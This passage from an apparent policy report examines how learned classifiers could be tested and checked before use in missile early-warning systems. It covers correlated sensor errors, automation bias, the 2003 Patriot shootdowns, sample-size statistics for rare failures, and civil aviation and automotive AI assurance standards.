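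Learned classifiers can introduce shared causes of error even when the sensors are independent, for example through their training data. Developers of a radar classifier need to know which tracks were launches, and the easiest way to find out is to check the satellite reports. Every infrared false alarm labeled "launch" in the radar data then trains the radar classifier to make the same mistake. The infrared and radar classifiers may also learn from launches at the same few test ranges and so do badly on the same unfamiliar launches.

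Developers might also adapt one foundation model for both sensors, which could give the two classifiers the same weaknesses. Using different models reduces this risk but does not remove it. In the simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, reflectors designed to fool one radar network fooled another 77% of the time. The AI weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested also tended to fail on the same events.

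Training infrared and radar classifiers on the same simulator mainly increases the risk of missing a real launch. If engineers wrongly estimate how long a new missile's motor burns, the simulator will produce both a wrong plume and a wrong flight path. Both classifiers could then reject the real missile, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that there had been no launch.

Testers can look for such dependence by recording both classifiers' outputs for the same events. If each wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 harmless events (1%), independent errors would coincide about once. Ten coincidences would mean that the classifiers share a tenth of their false alarms, which testing each one separately would not reveal.

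### Fusing the data before each sensor gives a verdict

*Sensor fusion* means combining data from several sensors. Some systems classify each sensor's data separately and then compare the results. Others feed all the measurements into one program, which returns a single result.

Chinese researchers have shown interest in the single-answer design. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes several studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military. Some of the studies used AI-assisted models to combine data on a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one output. Engineers associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang wanted to make detection faster and more automatic.

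China has built both large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it has the equipment for dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom argue that fusion undermines the practice because it can "erode the ability to trace detections back to distinct sensor modalities". Officers under time pressure may also accept a confident fused verdict without waiting for two separate ones. Richter and Tom also find a wider preference for speed, citing a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The main concern in those writings was missed threats, an emphasis that American military analysts did not share.

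This is evidence about research interests, and Richter and Tom do not claim to know how China's warning system works. They say that fusion does not prove the absence of a two-sensor rule and that no outsider can judge this with high confidence. The United States also works on fusion. The Pentagon's DIU has asked companies for a tool that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data, and the American processing station in Colorado already fuses data into event reports.

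The argument for fusion is that it can find signals too weak for either sensor to report alone. Suppose each sensor reports a launch only when a launch is at least 1,000 times as likely as a harmless source to produce its signal. A dim missile gives a ratio of 100 in the infrared and 100 on radar, so neither sensor reports it. If the sensors' errors are independent, the combined ratio is 100 × 100 = 10,000, and a fusion program with the same threshold reports the missile. Richter and Tom agree that fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep a system working when one sensor fails. The advantage should be greatest for targets such as cruise missiles and bombers, whose infrared signatures are much weaker than a ballistic missile's.

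The same calculation can hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose that a strange reflection gives an infrared ratio of 1,000,000, while a radar that would detect 99% of missiles detects nothing. The radar result has a ratio of about 0.01, so the combined ratio is again 10,000, the same as for two faint signals that agree. If the infrared program has never processed that kind of reflection, its ratio is probably wrong, and the fused score hides the best evidence of the error, which is the radar result.

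Designers can keep most of the benefit by running both methods. Each sensor's program classifies only that sensor's data, while a separate fusion program searches for weak signals and flags them to an operator. Officers should not count the fused result as a second confirmation, because it already includes the first sensor's data. Richter and Tom suggest much the same arrangement as a sign to look for in China, with separate assessments for each type of sensor and fused results in an advisory role.

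### Does a human operator supply the missing check?

An officer who reviews the classifier's output is useful as a second check only if their errors differ from the classifier's. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system has not flagged.

In an early experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students working without a computer. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

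Expertise only partly protects operators against wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. No group worked without suggestions, so the study does not show exactly how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

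Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to early warning. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and tested how they responded to advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more likely to over-trust AI. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

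Even a longer training course may not be enough to stop people from following a machine's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

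No experiment has measured how often warning officers catch a classifier's false alarms, but that rate affects how much an officer's approval raises the odds that an alarm is real. Suppose an officer passes on 99% of real attack alarms and, like the most experienced radiologists, makes the wrong call on 54% of the false ones. The officer's approval would then multiply the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.54, or about 1.8, raising a 0.1% chance that the alarm is real to about 0.2%.

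Experience with a warning classifier may also mislead operators. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, argue that such a system will correctly report "no attack" so often that people will overestimate its accuracy. Operators may then trust its "no attack" reports too much, even if they also learn to ignore its alarms because nearly all of them are false.

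### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. Patriot used rules written by engineers, not a learned classifier, but the cases are still among the best evidence on human checking because operators had minutes or less to review a machine's identification in real combat.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, found that the programmed description of such missiles was far too broad, because engineers had based it on types from around the world instead of those Iraq had.

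The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not responding. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some failures of this kind triggered no warning in the cockpit. Patriot treated a missing reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the missing reply could not also independently confirm that classification.

The crew had about one minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The Ministry of Defence summary concludes that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived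 Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, writes in his personal account *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

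According to the AI Incident Database's summary of the official American report, the battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the air defence coordination centre, which then also designated the jet's path as a missile track. If the centre was relying on the battery's data, its agreement added almost no evidence that the track was a missile.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley attributes the board's view to hindsight and instead blames the Army for trusting the automation and preparing its crews badly. He thinks the shootdowns were predictable, and had warned in 1992 against relying on automatic mode.

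The evidence on Patriot's automation is mixed. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one. It also engaged two friendly aircraft during the same 30 days, in which allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is only about one wrong engagement per 20,000 sorties, but it made nearly a fifth of Patriot's 11 engagements wrong because enemy missiles were so rare.

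The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and better sharing of tracks. The equipment and track sharing matter because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already have held fire, but lacked information that would have given them a reason to do so.

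### The false report about a Chinese ship

A recent press report concerns human checking of an AI chatbot's output. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN in September that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because the chatbot had falsely claimed that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Since the chatbot was not a sensor classifier, the case is not evidence of how well machines recognise missiles.

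*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the account given by CNN's four anonymous sources. An analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, which probably made it look more reliable. Aircraft were already in the air and a boarding party was preparing when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

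People missed the AI's error when they judged the finished report, and caught it when they went back to the source material. The military has not confirmed that the error nearly led it to board a Chinese ship, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. It may also be ordinary careless analysis, since the former Air Force intelligence officer Jacquelyn Schneider told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Three senators have since demanded investigations into reported military AI failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*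 (2026).

### What a useful human check needs

The officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and Petrov, who doubted the one in 1983, had information from outside the faulty system or some knowledge of its weaknesses. The Patriot crews had much less of both. Before an alarm occurs, a warning centre can arrange most of what an operator needs, but it cannot arrange extra time in the same way.

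The operator needs to see each sensor's measurements alongside the classifier's output, including any that contradict it. Falcone and colleagues imagine a future console that no longer shows these measurements, which would leave the operator able only to repeat the classifier's output. In a centre with two operators, one could judge the raw signal before seeing the classifier's score. This would add little delay because both operators could work at the same time.

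An operator with a minute to decide needs more specific guidance than "check the output". The display could list reasons to doubt the output, such as sunlight at an angle that can cause false alarms, an announced research launch or a sensor under repair. Staff can prepare this list at the start of each shift. They should also be free to cancel a report without fear of punishment. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's theatre rules already require a station to cancel a false report immediately and, if necessary, to shut down its reporting system to stop a fault from producing more false reports.

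Supervisors can give operators practice by inserting false alarms into their work and counting how many they catch. At one false attack alarm a year, an operator might see three in a three-year posting, while one inserted error a week would provide about 150. The inserted errors should include recordings of real launches that the classifier labels harmless. Otherwise, operators will learn to reject every alarm. Supervisors should reveal each error as soon as the operator has recorded a judgement, and should insert errors only on an isolated training console.

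Such practice would also measure how well operators distinguish real launches from false alarms. If they confirm 98% of real launches but only 20% of false alarms, their confirmation multiplies the odds of a real launch by 4.9. That would raise a 0.1% chance to only 0.5%, but it would raise the 50% chance after two independent alarms to 83%, if the operators' mistakes were also independent of the sensors'.

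Falcone and colleagues write that American planners allow 30 minutes from a reliable warning to the launch of land-based missiles, and that the launch sequence takes at least five of them. That leaves at most 25 minutes for detection, assessment, communication and the president's decision. By Marsh's figures, infrared detection, the first evaluation and radar confirmation take about 5.5 to 9.5 minutes, leaving roughly 15 to 20 for checking the warning, briefing the president and deciding. In Marsh's submarine example, the president has at most three minutes, so a careful check could take all of that time.

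A change of policy could add substantially to these minutes, but a faster classifier could not. Falcone and colleagues favour "decide-under-attack", a proposal by James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander. The president could order a delayed strike that would go ahead even if communications failed. Officers could keep checking the warning after the order, and the president could cancel the strike if the warning proved false. The proposal depends on enough American weapons surviving a first strike, which Falcone and colleagues think likely. They also admit that an opponent might send a convincing false signal through several systems at once, provoke the order, and then cut the communications that the president would need to cancel the strike.

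## How many tests are needed and what they prove

The calculations about second sensors and operators treated detection and false-alarm probabilities as known. Testers have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of cases, and the number of cases they need grows quickly as the permitted error rate falls.

### The bound from a test without errors

Suppose a classifier makes an error with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no errors look for the largest *p* that would still produce such a result 5% of the time:

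(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule's formal treatment to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. The 95% describes the test, not the classifier, and means that a classifier worse than the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

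Showing that the false-alarm probability is at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm, and showing that it is at most 0.000001 takes about 3 million. Showing that the detection probability is at least 0.99 takes 299 attack-like trials, all detected. The Space Force's operators see about 78,000 candidate events a year, so collecting 30,000 would take them under five months and collecting 3 million would take 38 years.

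By the same rule, if the Space Force's clutter filter kept all of the about 83 real events in its trial, the trial shows only that the filter discards at most 3.5% of real events.

### What one failure does

With one error allowed, testers need the chance of zero or one errors to be 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

This raises the number of cases by almost 60%.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Cases with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
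|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability at least 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| False-alarm probability at most 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| False-alarm probability at most 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

If the classifier misses one of 299 attack-like trials and testing stops there, the testers can claim a detection probability of only 0.984.

Testers must choose the plan before they start. If they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 after seeing one miss, a classifier that falls just short of 0.99 has a 7.6% chance of passing overall, not 5%. The 299-trial plan, which allows no misses, also rejects many good classifiers. One that misses 0.1% of launches, a tenth of the allowed rate, passes only 74% of the time. It would pass a 473-trial plan that allows one miss 92% of the time, so the longer test may be worth the extra trials.

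Developers will usually want to repair the classifier after a failure. A retrained classifier is a different program, so the test count restarts at zero. The case that exposed the fault can't serve as a test once the developers have used it for the repair.

### Counting independent cases

An infrared satellite may record hundreds of frames of one launch. If a thin cloud hides the plume in one frame, the cloud probably hides it in the next, so the second frame adds little information. The same problem affects two satellites' views of one launch and many tracks from one bank of sunlit cloud.

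The usual correction divides the number of cases by a *design effect*:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group, such as frames per launch, and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same group. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 600 segments of brain recordings, in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.6, are worth only about 48 independent segments. Adding more cases to a group soon stops helping, because a group is never worth more than 1/*ρ* independent cases, a limit that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also derives. With a correlation of 0.6, a million frames of one launch are worth fewer than two independent frames.

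Variants of one simulation can be even more alike. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that recommend industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so 45 questions gave little more information than one. If variants of a simulated attack were as similar, detecting 299 variants of one attack plan would provide about as much evidence as detecting one.

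To estimate *ρ*, testers can compare errors on pairs of cases from the same group. Let *p* be the overall error rate and *δ* the chance that both members of a pair are wrong. Then:

*ρ* = (*δ* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

For example, suppose the classifier gets 5% of frames wrong, and when it gets one frame wrong, it gets another frame from the same launch wrong 62% of the time. Then *δ* is 0.031 and *ρ* is 0.6.

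Testers should calculate the effective sample size from the errors rather than the raw scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) proves that the effective sample size for setting a cutoff depends on whether cases in a group fall on the same side of it. In one of the paper's examples, scores within a group have zero correlation, but which side of the cutoff they fall on has a correlation of 0.44. The effective sample size also changes with the cutoff. In a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent rows for a cutoff at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile.

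Testers cannot estimate *ρ* from a test without errors. They could estimate it at a stricter threshold, where the classifier misses some launches, but Noonan's result means the correlation may differ there. It is safer to count each launch, or each weather system that produces false tracks, as one case. *Model validation in machine learning* likewise recommends using the number of groups as the main measure of sample size.

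Having few groups also makes the estimate unreliable. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a correction that further reduces the effective sample size. At 95% confidence, the correction reduces it by about a quarter if the data come from ten launches and by about half if they come from five.

### The limit set by untested conditions

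Even 3 million independent cases give a bound only for the conditions they came from. Let *b* be the bound from the tests and *q* the share of real cases that come from untested conditions. The tests put no limit on the error rate in those conditions, so it could be as high as 1. The guaranteed bound for all cases is therefore:

(1 − *q*)*b* + *q*

| Independent cases without an error | Bound if *q* is 0.1% | Bound if *q* is 1% | Bound if *q* is 10% |
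|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.20% | 1.10% | 10.09% |
| 30,000 | 0.11% | 1.01% | 10.01% |
| 3 million | 0.1001% | 1.0001% | 10.0001% |

If *q* is 1%, the bound stays above 1% however many ordinary tests the testers run. Increasing the number of cases from 30,000 to 3 million lowers it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

For harmless events, testers can estimate *q* by checking recent events against the list of tested conditions. If 30,000 independent events all fall within the list, *q* is at most 0.01% by the rule of three. Adding this to a bound of 0.01% from the tests gives an overall bound of about 0.02%, with 90% confidence because either estimate might be wrong. The estimate of *q* no longer holds when conditions change; for example, *q* may be 100% on the first day of data from a newly launched satellite.

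Nobody can estimate *q* this way for attacks. A large attack would differ from every recorded launch in several respects at once, so *q* may be close to 1. If it is, the upper bound on missed attacks is also close to 1, and the tests guarantee almost nothing.

A smaller bound requires a reason to believe that the error rate in untested conditions is at most *u*, with *u* below 1. The total then becomes (1 − *q*)*b* + *qu*. Several reasons are possible, all weaker than a direct test.

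A rule can withdraw the classifier whenever a measurable condition, such as the satellite in use or the angle of the sun, is outside the tested range. Suppose *q* is 1%, the rule recognises 90% of the untested cases, and the replacement procedure is wrong 5% of the time. Then *u* is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.145, and the total with 30,000 ordinary tests falls from 1.01% to about 0.15%. Separate evidence is needed for the 90% figure, though a measurable condition is much easier to recognise than a strange new object.

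**Results from withheld conditions.** If developers withhold a different condition from training in each of several trials and the classifier handles every one well, it will probably handle the next new condition well. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for the similar question of how far to trust a development method that has always succeeded. If nothing is known beforehand, the chance of another success after *k* successes in *k* trials is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next condition causes trouble would be 1 in 12. At 95% confidence, ten successes show only that fewer than 26% of such conditions would cause trouble. Both figures assume that new conditions resemble random draws from the same population as the withheld ones. Conditions chosen by an opponent do not meet this assumption.

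A classifier that detects faint plumes may still miss brighter ones, even though brighter plumes ought to be easier to detect. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software generally lacks the continuity needed to infer success with bright plumes from success with faint ones, and that it can fail on odd combinations of ordinary inputs. Developers can design a classifier so that its score never falls as brightness rises, which would justify the inference for plumes that differ only in brightness.

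### The classic arguments against relying on tests

Engineers faced the same limits decades ago with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

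Some engineers hoped to shorten testing by recording how reliability improved as programmers fixed bugs and extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six real programs. For one of them, they projected that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. A missile warning classifier partly fits, because it receives about nine candidate events an hour and a computer could replay a year of them in much less time. But replaying the same year again would produce no new cases, so the supply of independent recordings limits the testing.

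Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion through probability. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half. To give a million failure-free hours the same odds, an assessor must either observe a million hours without failure or have strong reasons for confidence beforehand. Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

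In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that their paper of twenty years earlier had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the rule for judging answers were correct. In missile warning, there is the same doubt about whether the simulated missiles are realistic.

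In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free bound to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

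Waymo has since driven nearly that far. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) links to a report of 271 million in September. Waymo says its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50.

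This is strong evidence about serious injuries, which are more common than deaths. It does not contradict Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo collected many of those miles after opening its service to passengers. A warning classifier could similarly collect harmless cases in shadow operation, running on live data while nobody acts on its output. But it could run for decades in peacetime without collecting a single case of a nuclear attack.

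### Adding prior confidence

Assessors have some beliefs about how reliable a carefully built system is before they test it. *Bayesian inference* combines these beliefs, called the *prior*, with the test results. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and assessors can rarely justify that much detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, in a reply to the RAND study, that the method then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs.

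Suppose an assessor has confidence *a* that the false-alarm probability is at most *ε*, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger number, *b*. After *n* cases without a false alarm, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's belief is:

*a*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

The pessimistic prior puts every good classifier exactly at *ε* and every bad one just above *b*, where they are hardest to tell apart by testing. With *ε* at 0.00001 and *b* at 0.0001, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 8,300 cases to reach 95% confidence. One who starts 50% confident needs about 32,700, slightly more than the 30,000 required by the ordinary bound. The method therefore saves tests only for assessors with strong earlier evidence, such as experience with very similar classifiers. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers by one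 of the researchers behind the reply to RAND, accepts this limitation, stating that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to classifiers that make both false alarms and misses. It finds that the method can be too optimistic if the records count failures without giving their type. In one version of the analysis, the assessor knows the type and assumes only that the total error rate is above zero. A single failure then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. This is because the assessor's assumption allows for the possibility that a good classifier never makes that type of error, so on the most pessimistic reading the failure proves that this classifier is bad.

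Confidence can recover if the assessor has evidence that even good classifiers make some errors of each type. In one extreme example, however, this took about 10 trillion further successes, roughly a thousand times as many as it would have taken if the analysis had ignored the type of failure.

They also tested the assumption that cases are independent. When the assessor had some doubt about it, guaranteed confidence rose with the first successes but eventually fell towards zero as successes continued. A very long run without failures may mean only that conditions have stayed easy, which is a serious concern for a classifier that has operated through years of quiet peacetime. The results hold only until the software or its surroundings change, so confidence gained in peacetime does not apply in a crisis without further argument.

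### Testing more often where failures are likely

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of simulated cases needed by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use, then weighting each failure to correct for the difference. If a case *x* occurs with probability *f*(*x*) in real use and *g*(*x*) in the test, a failure on that case has weight *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*). The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of all failures divided by the total number of cases tested.

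Suppose a rare alignment of sun and cloud occurs in 1 of 100,000 harmless cases, and the classifier gives a false alarm in half of those. The false-alarm probability is 0.000005, so ordinary sampling would produce one false alarm in about 200,000 cases. Testers instead simulate 1,000 cases and give half of them the alignment. About 250 produce false alarms, and each is weighted by the alignment's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is 250 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.000005, which matches the true probability.

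The method assumes that testers know how often each condition occurs and that their sample covers every important way to fail. Suppose the classifier also gives a false alarm whenever a worn sensor views snow, which happens in 1 of 10,000 cases. There is a 95% chance that the other 500 simulated cases include no such case, which would make the estimate 21 times too low. If one appears, its weight of about 2 would make the estimate about 19 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem "under-coverage" and warns that it can make the estimate collapse.

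Recent work has made the sampling more efficient. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of sampling distributions as the test proceeds. In numerical examples, it accurately estimated failure probabilities down to 1 in 100,000 from fairly small samples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a limited number of samples. Neither method can supply how often events really occur. Testers can take the frequencies of harmless events from archived data, but they can only guess how often an attacker would choose a given missile, site or form of jamming.

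### When a stress test counts as evidence

A stress test presents difficult cases without trying to match their real frequency. Littlewood and Strigini regard it mainly as a way to find bugs, because engineers usually cannot define a scale of stress for software. An engineer can put twice the expected load on a bridge, but has no obvious way to test a classifier on cases twice as difficult as expected.

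Kaur, writing about tests of language models, shows that passing a harsh test counts only to the extent that bad systems fail it more often than good ones. If 90% of bad classifiers and 10% of good ones would fail, passing multiplies the odds that the classifier is good by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Ordinary tests would need about 4,400 cases without an error to distinguish an error rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% as strongly. If 90% of good classifiers would also fail the harsh test, passing it is no evidence that the classifier is good.

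Kaur chose these rates for illustration, so anyone who uses the argument has to measure them. One way is to build some classifiers with deliberate flaws, such as relying on the terrain around test ranges, and others without them, then run the same stress test on all of them. Even 20 classifiers of each kind would give only rough rates, which would apply only to flaws similar to the planted ones.

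## What evidence should admit a classifier to each role

Whoever admits a classifier to a warning system has to judge whether the test counts, stress tests and engineering arguments together are enough for the role. Aircraft and car regulators must make the same kind of judgement about learned components, and they have published much more about how they intend to do it than the military has.

### Civil standards for learned components

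The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides whether aircraft and their equipment may fly in Europe. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA moves much of the checking from the program to the data and the training process. The developer first defines an *operational design domain*, the conditions that the classifier must handle, with a range for each. The developer must then keep the test data separate from the training data, show that the data cover the whole domain, and test the classifier on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. Once the system is in service, the developer must also monitor whether inputs stay inside the domain.

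EASA also asks for a limit on the gap between the classifier's error rate in training and its error rate in use. One formula it suggests is:

gap < √{[*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *n*}

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the chance that the limit is wrong, and *d* measures how complicated a pattern this family of classifiers can fit. With 100,000 examples, a *d* of 1,000 and a *δ* of 0.05, the limit is 23 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for missile warning. EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose for large networks. The limits also depend on the data in use coming from the same source as the training data.

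None of this guidance is binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends it to systems that act with little or no human involvement. EASA took comments on that draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked since 2019 on a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE's list of documents gave a target of 31 December 2026.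 It is unclear whether the committee met the earlier date.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. By February 2026 ISO had listed it as due for revision (status code 90.92). The University of York's AMLAS method (2021) is guidance, not a standard. Developers follow six stages, from defining the system's scope to deploying the classifier, and each stage contributes part of a written safety argument.

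All four assume that developers can list the operating conditions in advance. EASA wants complete coverage of the list but does not prescribe how to demonstrate it. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose dividing each condition into small ranges and requiring at least one test in every combination. They tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Four of its five variables alone give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60, or about 6.1 million, combinations, but they had only 1.97 million recorded states. They cut the number of combinations by about 60%, mainly by removing those that are physically impossible or pose no danger, and listed those still untested.

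A list like this might have helped the Soviet engineers before 1983, because it could have included the sun's position, cloud height and the satellite's viewing angle. But a motor that nobody has observed has no range on the list, so coverage can reach 100% without it. Stefani and colleagues also point out that covering a combination does not guarantee that the system handles it correctly.

### Following one requirement to its evidence

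*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. The example shows how a safety goal becomes a test and where the connection between them is weak.

1. Safety engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From the expected number of signs, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance, they derive a requirement to detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres.
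2. Developers translate this, together with limits on false detections and position errors, into a measure that they can compute. The classifier must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines all three kinds of error.
3. The classifier must reach that score across a list of conditions: four levels of rain, four of fog, four angles of glare, three levels of light, three degrees to which something hides the sign, and three levels of damage to the sign.
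4. The data must include every feasible combination of those conditions. The developers have about 52,000 images from German roads. They remove signs that do not exist in Britain, where the car will drive, and add synthetic images because heavy rain is too rare in the data.
5. People who did not develop the classifier build a separate set of test images, including combinations that human drivers find difficult. The chosen classifier keeps its score at or above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

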